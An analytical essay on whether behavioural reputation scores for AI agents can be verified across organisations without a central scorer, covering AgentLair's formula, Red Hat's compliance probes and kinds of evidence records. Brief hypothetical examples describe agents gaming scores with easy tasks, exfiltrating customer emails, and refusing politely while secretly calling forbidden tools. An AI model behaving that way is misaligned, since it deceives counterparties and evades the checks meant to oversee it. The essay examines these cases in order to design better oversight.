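# Reputation systems for AI agents across organisations: can behavioural scores be verified without a central scorer?

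## What a behavioural score is for, and what it means to verify one

A reputation system collects records of how its members have behaved and turns them into something a stranger can consult before dealing with a member. Credit scores and seller ratings on online marketplaces both work this way. Several companies, standards projects and research groups are now building reputation systems for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as calling software tools, buying services or hiring other agents. An agent usually works for one organisation, its operator, which runs it and is responsible for it. But the agent may deal with many other organisations, and they would like to know how it has behaved elsewhere. A behavioural score is a number meant to summarise that behaviour. The scorer is whoever computes the number, and the people who use it mostly have to take the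 scorer's word for it. The question here is how far they could avoid having to do so.

Many businesses do not even know whose agents are visiting them. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, gives figures from the security company Arkose Labs. Among the agent sessions that the company judged to be honest traffic, only 2.3% came with verified information about the agent's identity and the party behind it. The company put 77.4% of all agent sessions in that honest group, so a business that simply blocked agents would turn away a lot of honest custom. (The classification is Arkose's own.)

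### Two agents and a supplier

In an invented example, two purchasing agents contact a machine-parts supplier on the same morning, and the supplier has never dealt with either. One has a record of 847 sessions at 14 organisations and presents a score of 82 out of 100. The other is five minutes old. The older agent's figures come from a sample on AgentLair's *Portable Reputation*, a page advertising a product that the company planned to release in the third quarter of 2026. The newer agent comes from *The Five-Layer Agent Trust Model* (Pico, 2026), an essay written for the same company. The example is not evidence that AgentLair's product works.

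Both agents hold valid cryptographic keys, can show that a real company has authorised them to buy, and ask for the same permissions to read the catalogue, request a quote and place orders up to some limit. As Pico points out, these checks give the same result for both agents. Pico has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right, because none of the checks covers how an agent behaves.

Identity concerns who an agent is, authorisation what it may do and on whose behalf, and reputation what it has done. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification that ties an agent to an internet domain name and a key, and leaves authorisation to each application. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual's draft for a proposed agent protocol, keeps identity and conduct on separate scales and forbids implementers to conflate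 them. An agent in the draft's top identity tier can have a behavioural score of 0.30 out of 1, while an agent with weaker identity evidence can have 0.85.

Much of the standards work does not cover reputation, some of it deliberately. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardising how bots and agents prove who sent them, and its charter, *Web Bot Auth* (2025), puts "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots" out of scope. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a project on identification, authorisation, delegation and logging. The initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which is the supplier's case. The project is still soliciting comments, according to its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and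 Authorization*.

Advice to businesses has the same gap. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, names three requirements: a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authorisation, and accountability with the power to revoke. An agent created five minutes ago could meet all three. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026) would have a service check the operator's signature and the customer's permission, then apply its own limits, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. Those limits are an alternative to a score because they work on an agent with no history. A supplier that ships only against prepayment has little need to know the buyer's past. A score becomes valuable when the supplier wants to extend credit, share drawings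 or reserve capacity, and cannot easily undo the harm.

### The cold-start problem

The cold-start problem is the difficulty of judging an agent without a usable record. Even an experienced agent can face it, because its record may stay where the agent earned it. Pico's example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which scores agents within a single deployment, so an agent with 950 points out of 1,000 at one company starts at zero at the next. A portable score is meant to prevent this.

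A portable score helps a genuine newcomer much less. The supplier can use it to tell the veteran from the newcomer, but not to tell an honest newcomer from an attacker. An apparent newcomer may also be an old agent whose operator discarded its name, along with its bad record, minutes earlier. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agent markets, draws on older research about cheap pseudonyms, which found that reputation disciplines people less when a replacement identity costs little.

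Designers have chosen different starting points for newcomers. *Anduin* (2026), which derives ratings from the network of payments between agents and services, leaves a newly listed provider unrated until some related buyer has used it. Hood's draft recommends a neutral score between 0.40 and 0.60, so an agent whose score has fallen to 0.30 would do better to start again under a new identity, unless new identities are hard to obtain. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) gives the newcomer a starting reputation based on the reputations of the members who endorse it. The supplier's question then applies to the endorsers, which may be progress if they have something to lose. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for agents in software engineering, lists cold start among its open challenges.

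### Reputation and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) usefully distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that whoever is delegating a task sets according to the context. An agent with a strong reputation can therefore fall short of the threshold for a particular high-stakes task.

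The supplier is the relying party, meaning that it consults the score to decide whether to deal with the agent. It might accept a score of 82 for a small order but not for ninety days' credit. AgentLair's sample breaks the 82 into scores for separate kinds of work, including 91 for financial conduct and 78 for access to data, and a supplier about to share confidential drawings would care more about the 78. AgentLair therefore lets relying parties set their own weightings. In its example, doubling the weight on finance and halving the weight on running code gives an agent a score of 88. The supplier can make these choices however it likes, so they need no outside verification, but the history behind the score does. Tomašev and colleagues include the word "verifiable" in their definition of that history, but in a working system somebody has to make it verifiable.

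The history comes from reporters, the organisations or agents that submit records or ratings of another agent's conduct. AgentLair writes that each of the 14 organisations in the example contributes evidence, but it also describes the agent itself streaming data on its tool calls, timing and outcomes to the company. The agent being assessed therefore supplies part of its own record.

By late 2026, several firms offer scores or have announced them. Experian (2026), the credit bureau, launched Agent Trust in April, with a registry that updates agents' scores based on behaviour and other risk signals. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* lists the payment company Nuvei and the web-security firms Akamai and F5 among those rating conduct, and criticises the field for splitting into closed bureaus, though its author has a commercial stake in an alternative.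 Ant International called its own Agent Trust Rating "proprietary" in a press release quoted in Pico's *Why Agent Trust Cannot Be Proprietary*. RNWY's *AI Agent Trust Scores*, by contrast, says it shows the calculation behind every number. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up the community's opinion of a tool or data source and, after using it, file a rating with evidence.

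### Hashes, signatures and signed tokens

Nearly every claim that a score is "verifiable" rests on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. For hash functions considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If an organisation publishes the hash of a record today, anyone who later receives the record can recompute the hash and detect an alteration, but they can't tell from the hash whether the original record was true.

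A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a particular message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If the message changes, the check fails. The check cannot establish whether the message was true when it was signed, or whether a thief has since copied the private key.

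A signed token is a few statements with a signature attached, often in the JSON Web Token (JWT) format. In AgentLair's design, the agent carries a JWT containing its score, the numbers of sessions and organisations, a confidence figure and the anomaly rate. The supplier fetches AgentLair's public keys and can then check the token without asking AgentLair about this agent.

A signed score can still be stolen or out of date. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that anyone who obtains a plain "bearer" token can present it, like a cinema ticket. The remedy is to bind the token to a key and require the presenter to prove that it holds the key. An agent that deserved a score of 82 in March may not deserve it in June, so Hood's draft has the scorer sign the time of computation along with the score. It recommends that relying parties accept scores up to 30 seconds old for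 a purchase and up to 24 hours old for a read-only query. With the 30-second limit, the scorer has to stay online after all to keep issuing fresh tokens.

### The four checks

If the older agent's token passes the signature check, the supplier knows something about the score of 82, but less than the word "verified" suggests. It helps to divide verification into four checks: origin, evidence, calculation and prediction.

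Verifying a score's origin means confirming who signed it. The supplier can do this alone in a fraction of a second if it has the right public key. Hood's draft requires relying parties to check the signature, the numerical range and the date, and to confirm that they recognise the issuer. A score would pass all of these checks even if an employee of the scorer had typed it in by hand.

Verifying the evidence means checking whether the records behind the score are true and complete. If the sample token's anomaly rate of 0.012 counts sessions, about ten of the 847 were anomalous. If the operator had switched off monitoring for another forty sessions, all of them anomalous, the true rate would be 50 in 887, or 5.6%, but the supplier would receive the same token with a valid signature. Hashing the 847 records would not reveal the omission, because they are all authentic.

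Even if the records are true and complete, the scorer might have made a mistake or favoured a paying customer. Verifying the calculation means checking that the scorer applied its stated rule. The four component scores in AgentLair's sample average 85.75, so the score of 82 is not their plain average. There may be an innocent reason, such as unequal weights or AgentLair's allowance for the age of the evidence. But the supplier cannot recalculate the score from the token, because it would need the underlying records and the exact rule.

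Prediction concerns whether the score forecasts conduct, which is what the supplier wanted to know. An honest, correctly computed 82 earned on 847 stationery orders may not predict how an agent will handle a large order for machined parts on credit. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent's owner can also change. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The old record would still be accurate, but irrelevant to how the agent now behaves.

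A score can pass one of these checks and fail another. An average of ratings may forecast nothing, even if anyone can recompute it exactly. A score whose formula is hidden from outsiders may still forecast well, and a relying party with enough past cases could find that out by comparing scores with outcomes.

### What "without a central scorer" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and advocates of decentralised reputation slide between them.

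"Without a central scorer" can mean that no single party computes the score. Hood's draft takes this approach, modelled on credit bureaus. Several scorers rate the same agent, each with a formula that it may keep private, and the relying party chooses which scorer to believe. This competition limits any one scorer's power but does little to verify the scores. If one scorer gives the purchasing agent 82 and another gives it 64, the supplier learns only that they disagree. If both give it 82, they may have relied on the same bad reports.

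Verifying a score can also mean that anyone can recompute it. This is possible even with only one scorer, provided it publishes its rule and the records are available. The supplier, a rival, or a suspicious customer can run the rule and check whether the result is 82. Recomputing the score checks the calculation and makes the scorer replaceable, which is very useful, but it doesn't recover the forty missing sessions.

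In the strongest sense, verifying a score means not having to trust any party. The title of ERC-8004, "Trustless Agents", suggests this meaning. AgentLair advertises verification with "no runtime dependency" on the company, but this removes only a network call, not the need for trust. To verify a score in this sense, the supplier would have to establish that every record is true and that none is missing, without trusting the operator, the scorer or any of the 14 organisations. This is much harder than distributing the computation or repeating it. A public ledger can preserve a false report, so a report's presence there doesn't show that it is true.

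How close a system can come depends on the work. Tomašev and colleagues observe that some tasks, such as formal code verification and mathematical proof, allow "trustless" delegation because checking the result doesn't require judging the agent's character, while open-ended tasks need either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. A purchasing agent's record covers both kinds of task. If the agent paid through a public ledger, the supplier can confirm for itself that a payment arrived before the due date. But the supplier has to rely on someone's account to know whether the agent disputed an invoice in good faith.

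## Turning conduct into numbers: consistency, restraint, transparency and conduct across organisations

Somebody has to decide which conduct earns points before the supplier can check how a score was calculated. AgentLair has published much of its answer, which makes its design the best worked example available and also the easiest to criticise. *From 0 to 41* (Pico, 2026) describes the scoring software as it stood on 21 April 2026, with weights, pieces of code and the score AgentLair gave its own agent, which is also called Pico. AgentLair's *Agent Trust Score Explorer* describes the agent as a Claude-based one that has been building AgentLair itself.

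### AgentLair's formula

The software scores three dimensions from 0 to 100, using thirteen signals.

| Dimension and weight | Signal | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, 0.3571 | Session timing | Equal gaps between sessions |
| | Tool use | The same mix over 7 days as over 90 |
| | Errors | The same error rate over 7 days as over 90 |
| | Working hours | Activity at the same hours each day |
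| Restraint, 0.4286 | Permitted scope used | 60% of the available categories |
| | Credential reads | Two or fewer per session; ten or more earn zero |
| | Rate limits | Few results cut off by a limit; 10% or more earn zero |
| | Escalation | Some, but not much; none at all earns 0.6 |
| | Permission growth | Nothing yet: every agent gets 0.75 |
| Transparency, 0.2143 | Audit coverage | Many logged events, of several kinds |
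| | Hash-chain integrity | Log entries that link correctly to the entry before |
| | Sign-in record | Few failed authentications |
| | Activity reports | Reports from the agent on every active day |

The timing signal uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between sessions divided by their average. An agent that starts work at nine every morning has a coefficient of zero and gets the full score, while an agent with a coefficient of 2 gets zero. For tool use, the software calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. The scope signal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the curve's maximum score is 1, an agent that uses 75% of its permitted categories gets 0.61 and one that uses 90% gets 0.14.

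The weights look more precise than they are. AgentLair planned five dimensions and gave the three working ones 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15. The other 0.30 belonged to resilience and "cross-org coherence", which the company had not built, so it divided the three weights by 0.70 to make them add up to 1. Its own agent scored 27 for consistency, 42 for restraint and 64 for transparency:

0.3571 × 27 + 0.4286 × 42 + 0.2143 × 64 = 41.4

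AgentLair reported this as 41. Anyone can check that last step with a calculator, but readers can't check how the thirteen signals produced the 27, the 42 and the 64, because Pico gives neither the weights within each dimension nor the log.

New agents start with a score of 30. *MCP-I Needs a Level 4* (Pico, 2026), a proposal to extend an identity specification for agents, states that an agent's own conduct outweighs this starting score after roughly 100 observations. The software counts at most 15 observations per active day to stop agents from flooding the system with events, so a new agent can reach that point in about a week.

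### The jump from 28 to 41

Shortly before AgentLair's agent scored 41, it scored 28. Nothing about its conduct accounts for the difference.

Each entry in AgentLair's log should contain a hash of the entry before it, so that altering an entry later breaks a link. The first version of the software compared that hash with the earlier entry's identifier, a random string, so the two could never match. The developers corrected the comparison and the tests passed. The agent then scored zero for transparency. Repeating the earlier sum with 0 in place of 64 gives 27.6.

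A rule in the software set the whole dimension to zero if chain integrity was zero, meaning that no link in the chain could be verified. Pico gives two causes. The more likely one, which Pico mentions more briefly, is that the software recomputed each hash from only 8 of the record's 18 columns, so it would have got the wrong answer every time. Pico mainly blames the hosting service, which runs several copies of the program at once, each with its own chain. A link breaks wherever entries from two copies meet, but this would break only some of the links and so would not trigger the rule. The developers fetched all 18 columns and relaxed the rule. Chain integrity rose to 0.42, transparency to 64 and the score to 41.

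The more natural conclusion is that a programming error took 13 points off an agent and put it a level lower, among the "interns". Pico instead concludes that the system worked, since it caught a real integrity failure in the log. The software's confidence figure reflects how many events it has counted, and counting more would not reveal that it is hashing the wrong columns. The figure was 0.999 when the agent had 41 points, and Pico writes of it that "there's no uncertainty about the measurement". It would have been about as high for the wrong score, because the log held about 5,000 events at the time.

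### The penalty for looking too good

AgentLair marks down agents whose scores look too good or too uniform, on the theory that real agents vary and a flawless record is probably a façade. If all three dimensions exceed 95, it multiplies the total by 0.85. If the three scores are merely very close together (a variance below 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1), it multiplies the total by 0.90.

The idea is reasonable, but the published rule can lower an honest agent's total when its conduct improves. Suppose an agent with a long record has 100 for consistency, 95 for restraint and 80 for transparency. Its total is 93.6, with no penalty. If it raises its transparency to 90, the three scores are close enough to trigger the second rule, and the total falls to 86.1. Pico writes that nobody can get above about 85 even by gaming everything, but a cheat who has read the code can get 93.6 by keeping one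 dimension a little worse than the others.

### What the signals reward

An agent can earn full marks for consistency while doing harm. For example, a purchasing agent could dispute every tenth invoice in bad faith, always at the same hour and with the same tools. Pico states explicitly that a steady error rate scores better than a changing one, even when the steady rate is high.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, but for a better reason. The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from capability, so they report accuracy as well. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and defined outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, and an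 agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. AgentLair has no accuracy figure to accompany its consistency score, because none of its thirteen signals records whether the agent did its job well.

A break in consistency is still a useful warning. If a thief copies an agent's private key, the signatures remain valid but the pattern of tool use may change, and a supplier would want to investigate. AgentLair, however, treats consistency as merit. NBTP, a draft protocol submitted to the IETF in April 2026, is more careful. Anyone who runs it without a validated baseline must disclose this and report the results as deviations, not as threat verdicts.

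The timing signals also penalise agents for working irregular hours. AgentLair's agent got 27 for consistency because it runs unscheduled sessions as well as scheduled ones. Pico rightly calls this score honest, but it doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. A purchasing agent that orders whenever stock runs low will have similarly irregular timing. If its orders come at random, the coefficient of variation is about 1, which earns half marks for timing on a linear scale, while a fraudulent agent that runs at 2 a.m. every night would get full marks.

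Restraint is the most promising of the three dimensions, because a supplier cares whether an agent reads credentials it doesn't need. But the scope signal partly reflects how many permissions the operator grants, rather than how the agent behaves. An agent that uses three of ten permitted categories scores 0.14, although most people would call that restrained. If the operator withdraws permission for five of the categories the agent never uses, the same conduct earns full marks. It is sensible to encourage operators to grant fewer permissions in this way. The fixed 0.75 for permission growth is harder to defend. If the five signals count equally, that constant alone supplies 15 of the agent's 42 points.

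Scoring transparency depends heavily on who reports an agent's conduct. At first AgentLair scored only an agent's dealings with AgentLair's own services, and Pico concedes that an agent could behave perfectly there and recklessly everywhere else. To address this, AgentLair let agents report what they do elsewhere. When the software counts observations, an agent's unsigned report has 0.7 times the weight of an event that AgentLair observed directly, and a signed report has 0.85 times the weight. An agent that reports nothing gets a neutral 0.5 on the reporting signal, and regular reports can only raise it.

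Pico goes further and writes that external events can never reduce the score. This is doubtful because the software feeds the same events into all three dimensions. An agent that honestly reports a burst of failures could presumably lose points for unstable errors. Either way, an operator scores best by reporting every day and leaving out whatever looks bad. Another AgentLair page describes the observations as signed by the environment that witnessed them, "not self-reported by the agent", but this doesn't match the April code. Hood's draft has the simpler rule that properties an agent attests about itself should get no weight.

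Operators can also raise an agent's score by paying for a higher plan. On the free plan the reporting signal stops at 0.60 however faithfully the agent reports, while on the top plan it can reach 1.0. Pico acknowledges that this "creates upgrade pressure". If the four transparency signals count equally, the top plan adds up to 10 points to the transparency score and about 2 to the overall score. Free-plan agents' own reports also count for half as much towards confidence. The effect on the overall score is small, but the supplier can't tell from a score how much of it is due to the operator's plan.

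### The same words with other meanings

AgentLair's other pages define the dimensions differently. Its *Concepts* documentation describes a score out of 1,000, with four dimensions worth up to 250 points each. "Behavioral" measures how many observations there are, "consistency" how recent the latest one is, "reputation" how varied the topics are, and "transparency" what share of the observations organisations have agreed to make visible to others.

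As described, none of the four measures depends on whether the agent behaved well. An agent that recently cheated many organisations in varied ways could reach the top tier, which the page labels "verified", if its victims shared their observations. An honest agent would lose points if its clients kept their records private. The actual software may work more sensibly, but a relying party has only the description to go on.

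Pico's later, undated post, *How We Score AI Agent Trust (And Why Behavioral Consistency Beats Identity)*, gives the company's agent a score of 45, based on component scores of 37, 42 and 64. The April weights produce exactly that total, but the definitions have changed. Restraint now mainly measures how often an agent probes capabilities it lacks, and transparency measures whether it reports errors honestly. The agent scores 42 for restraint in both posts. Pico attributed that score to a healthy use of scope and reasonable escalation in April, but the later post explains it by saying that "autonomous agents probe boundaries intentionally". A supplier with confidential drawings would react quite differently to those two explanations.

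The thresholds for the levels have changed too. "Senior" starts at 60 on the Explorer page and at 65 in the April post, so an agent with a score of 62 is "senior" on the first and "junior" in the second. Such changes are natural in a young product, but a signed score means little without the version of the rule that produced it, and AgentLair's sample token has no field for that.

The later definition of transparency is better, if somebody can measure it. Pico admits that AgentLair can't check whether an agent's calls to outside services succeeded, so it can assess only whether the agent's error reports look plausible. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more direct test for agents on benchmarks, which compares the agent's claim of success with the outcome. It also re-runs the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and reports the findings beside the recorded score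 without changing it. Commerce usually has no grader to re-run, and the nearest equivalent is the customer, who knows whether the goods arrived.

### Testing an agent against its own description

All of AgentLair's signals come from watching an agent at work. *Auditing behavioral compliance* (August 2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that instead tests whether an agent keeps to its declared capabilities. Agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol publish an "agent card" listing their skills, and AgentTrust writes test requests, or probes, from the card.

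Red Hat's example is a weather agent that declares one skill, looking up current conditions. Some probes fall within that skill ("What's the weather in Paris?") and some fall well outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting. The most useful probes are near misses, where Red Hat found that violations cluster. For example, a question about how much snow Boston got last winter is about weather but needs historical data.

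A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the tester can see inside the agent, AgentTrust also checks which tools it called. A reply with no violation keeps its rating. If the agent used a declared tool on an out-of-scope request, AgentTrust halves the rating. If the agent answered a weather question from memory, the rating becomes zero. If the agent called even one undeclared tool in any probe, its entire trust score becomes zero. Red Hat reasons that an agent might politely refuse a request while calling a forbidden tool in the background, so its replies are no longer evidence of how it behaves.

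This suits the supplier's question in one respect, because it sets a standard, the agent's own declaration, whereas AgentLair mostly compares an agent with its own past. A standard is useful here because an agent's behaviour can be consistent and still harmful.

However, the veto depends on correctly judging which tools are "undeclared". Agent cards list skills rather than tools, so a language model decides whether each tool fits a declared skill, and one wrong decision can wipe out a good agent's score. An operator could also write a card so broad that few tools would count as undeclared. Red Hat acknowledges that the judge and the agent may share the same weaknesses, and that the method is harder to apply to agents with dozens of rarely used tools. So far the method covers only single exchanges, which excludes most of what happens in a purchase.

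The supplier could run the probes and rate the replies itself, without a scorer. But it can't see the agent's tool calls unless the operator gives it access, and without them it can't detect an agent that refuses politely in its reply but misbehaves anyway. It also has to assume that the agent it tested is the same one it will deal with.

### The dimensions in Hood's draft

Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft aims at a common vocabulary and leaves the formula to each scorer. It names five dimensions:

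- *Provenance*: how well the scorer can trace the agent's identity.
- *Attestation*: technical evidence about how the agent's software ran.
- *Behavioural history*: how often the agent exceeded its scope or budget, whether it escalated correctly, and how long it has been in service.
- *Peer reputation*: signals from agents and authorities outside the scorer.
- *Compliance*: how well the agent has recently followed governance policy.

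Only some of this is conduct. Provenance includes how the agent proved its identity at registration, even though the draft stresses keeping identity and conduct separate. The draft also recommends that a low score for provenance or attestation dominate the total, so an agent with weak identity evidence would find it hard to score well, however it behaved.

Hood also warns against scores that mainly reflect obedience to the scorer's own policies, because they measure whether the scorer trusts the agent, not whether the agent is trustworthy. The warning partly applies to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, where compliance with policy makes up a quarter of the score. That is reasonable inside a single company, which wrote the policy and wants agents to follow it. But a supplier has no reason to care about another firm's rules on, say, naming files.

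Behavioural history is the dimension closest to what the supplier wants, but the draft lists exactly how to compute it as an open item.

### Conduct across organisations

An organisation dealing with an agent for the first time cares most about how the agent treated other organisations that were new to it, but these designs mostly don't measure this. AgentLair's April formula had no term for it, and AgentLair's own agent had a record at only one organisation. Hood's draft reserves a place for peer reputation but doesn't define it, and its value in the example is "null". *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a detailed draft for scoring agents across many sessions, covers only one operator's systems and leaves the rest to a companion document.

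Pico (2026), in *Three teams converged on agent trust. Nobody owns cross-org aggregation*, illustrates the need to combine records of conduct across organisations with the example of a billing agent that works for three software companies. In its seventh week at the first, the agent starts sending customers' email addresses to an unknown destination, and the company ends the contract. The other two see only clean logs and valid credentials, so they keep the agent until each discovers the problem for itself.

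AgentLair's response in May 2026 was a public query that lists which organisations have submitted records about an agent in the past 90 days, with the number of records and the dates. Pico writes that this answers the only question the second company needs to ask, namely who else has seen the agent and how recently. That can't be right. The second company would learn that the first had dealings with the agent, but not that the first had dismissed it. Pico does say that AgentLair has still to design the protocol for what each organisation would summarise and publish. (By then, according to the same post, the company's scoring used six dimensions, and none of the six was about conduct across organisations.)

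A useful dimension would start from outcomes that the other party can observe. For a purchasing agent, these include whether it paid on time, kept to the agreed terms, stayed within the access it received, and lost any contract for cause. Each needs a denominator, since two late payments in 800 orders is a much better record than two in five. The dimension would also separate kinds of work, because the 14 organisations in AgentLair's sample may each have asked the agent to do something different.

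AgentLair's reserved name, "coherence", suggests a measure of whether the agent behaves the same way everywhere. This would have the same problem as consistency, because an agent that cheats everyone equally would be perfectly coherent. A greater risk to the supplier is an agent that behaves well towards large customers and badly towards small ones, which an average would conceal. If 13 organisations report conduct worth 90 and one reports conduct worth 10, the average is 84, the same as for an agent that gets 84 everywhere. A scorer should therefore publish the worst result for each kind of work next to the average, along with the number of organisations behind it. The usefulness of the worst result depends on the evidence for it, since the 10 might come from a competitor with a grudge.

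How quickly a score responds also matters. Pico wants a week's change in an agent's conduct to lower its score before the next company finishes signing it up. That seems right for theft, but for a disputed invoice it would be better to wait until somebody has settled who was at fault.

### One number or several

Any weighted average lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. Under AgentLair's weights, an agent with no restraint at all and full marks otherwise would score 57, well above the company's own agent. Two quite ordinary agents can also end up with the same total:

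| Agent | Consistency | Restraint | Transparency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 64 |
| B | 45 | 80 | 65 | 64 |

A supplier about to open its drawings to the buyer should prefer agent B, and one planning its production around regular orders might prefer agent A. The score of 64 doesn't help either supplier choose. Sato makes the same point about choosing agents for tasks. For irreversible steps, the draft recommends the agent that best judges when to ask a human, and for urgent routine work, the one that most often finishes. Sato allows a composite score for people to read, but forbids using it as the sole basis for any automated change to an agent's authority.

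Separate scores can still be measured badly. For example, Sato's judgement score falls sharply when an agent asks for required human help and nobody answers before the deadline, even though the missed deadline may well be the human's fault.

Averages are most misleading when failures are rare and severe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on measuring reliability, describes this pattern as common for agents, with most failures benign but some catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall average and treat it as a hard constraint. But their separate safety score can still be the same for an agent whose violations a supplier could tolerate and one whose violations it might not survive. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that commits the gravest kind of violation, with a severity of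 1, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks.

One remedy is to let a very bad result override the average. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), an open framework from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, combines ten scores from an agent's recorded run. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so without an override an agent with zero for security and 100 for everything else would get 92. The framework therefore caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool results or execution integrity falls to 29.9 or below. This prevents the worst scoring errors but makes the total drop sharply at the threshold. An agent with 100 for everything else would get 94 with a security score of 30, but only 30 with a security score of 29.9. The cap also doesn't cover instruction integrity, which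 tests whether an attacker has replaced the user's request, so an agent with zero there and 100 for everything else would still get 85. Nag and colleagues describe the weights as defaults that nobody has yet calibrated, and AgentLair gives no data for its weights either. Testing whether any of these totals predicts harm would require evidence from real outcomes.

A total score also hides missing data. Hood reports peer reputation as "null", so a relying party can see that nobody has measured it. AgentLair fills such gaps with a constant or spreads the missing weight over the other dimensions, so the result looks complete.

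A single number is enough when the stakes are low and the supplier can undo a mistake, for instance when it decides whose request for a quote to answer first. For larger decisions, the supplier needs the component scores. Hood recommends that scorers publish them so that relying parties can apply their own weights, although the composite remains authoritative unless they do. Pico, in the proposal to extend the identity specification, calls a single trust number "gameable" and requires at least three dimensions. Yet by default the same proposal shares only five fields between organisations: the total, the level, the confidence, the time and the trend. The reason given is privacy, which justifies keeping raw logs inside an organisation. But sharing three two-digit component scores would reveal very little about anybody's business, and the supplier could use them to tell agent A from agent B.

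## Recording evidence that outsiders can check

Component scores help the supplier only if the records behind them are sound. Suppose one of the 14 organisations in the older purchasing agent's history is a foundry that sold the agent £8,000 of metal castings and was paid nine days late. The supplier would like to know about the delay before it offers credit. How far it can rely on a record of the delay depends on who could write, change or withhold that record.

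### Six kinds of record

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Record | What it proves | Who could forge it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | The holder of the agent's key made this claim | The agent or its operator | Almost nothing |
| Operator's log | The operator recorded this | The operator | Storage, plus an outsider to keep hashes of the log |
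| Counterparty's signed report | A named organisation makes this claim | The counterparty | Staff time, and perhaps a customer |
| Receipt with both signatures | Both sides put their names to the same text | The two sides together, or one party with both keys | Compatible software on both sides |
| Payment proof | Money moved between two accounts at a certain time | Hardly anyone, but one party may own both accounts | A transaction fee, and some privacy |
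| Record from trusted hardware | A particular program produced this output | The chip's maker, or anyone who extracts its key | Suitable processors, and a program that outsiders can inspect |

An agent's own report is weak evidence even with a valid signature, because whoever holds the key can sign "paid on time" as easily as "paid late". A signed report can at least establish what the agent said and when. In *MolTrust Protocol Sprint*, Lars describes how this works at MolTrust, a Zurich company that runs a registry of agents. The agent signs a prediction and publishes its hash before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't change the prediction later. But it could also sign the opposite prediction and publish that hash, then reveal only the prediction that came true.

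An operator's log usually holds more detail, and the agent may be unable to alter it. In Sato's draft, the component that enforces the operator's policies signs every entry, and scores may use only these entries. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a design paper without performance tests, Zou, Guo and colleagues keep the agent's signing key in the kernel, the protected core of the operating system. These measures work mainly against a dishonest agent. An operator that administers the machine is harder to guard against. Kroehl (2026) concedes in *Trust Without Trusting* that a compromised host can evade MolTrust's own kernel-level monitoring. Sato's draft also lets the humans in charge mark a reversed decision as externally caused, which removes it from one of the agent's scores but leaves the log intact. Operators have good uses for such logs. For example, the IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) specifies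 records of agents' conversations so that operators can find where an agent departed from its instructions. But the supplier would be relying on a record kept by the party that wants the credit.

A signed report from the foundry is better, because neither the agent nor its operator can write or alter it. The foundry may still lie, perhaps to hide its own late delivery. It also gains little by reporting and may lose a customer.

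If both sides sign the same text, neither can later deny signing it. Requiring two keys makes forgery harder only where it is hard to obtain a recognised identity for each key, since anyone can generate two keys on a laptop in a second. Kroehl's argument that a forger would have to steal one of the keys is therefore too optimistic.

Payment proofs cover less but are much harder to fake. In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a rating can optionally include the sender's and recipient's addresses, the blockchain and the transaction's identifier. The supplier could use these details to look up when the foundry's money arrived. It would still need the agreed terms to know that the payment was nine days late, so a payment proof is most useful alongside a receipt that both sides signed.

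Trusted hardware isolates a program and signs a statement of which program ran. If the supplier knows that this program logs every order the agent sends, the operator can't secretly replace it with one that skips the bad orders. In *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the original draft of the standard, a program on the blockchain checks the hardware's statement, with no human judge. But the operator still decides what reaches the isolated program, so it could feed in false messages, or run the agent on an ordinary machine whenever it wanted no record. The hardware also can't detect whether the castings arrived. It belongs at the bottom of the table for what it proves about a computation, but its record of events outside the computer is no more reliable than its inputs.

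### Hash chains and Merkle trees

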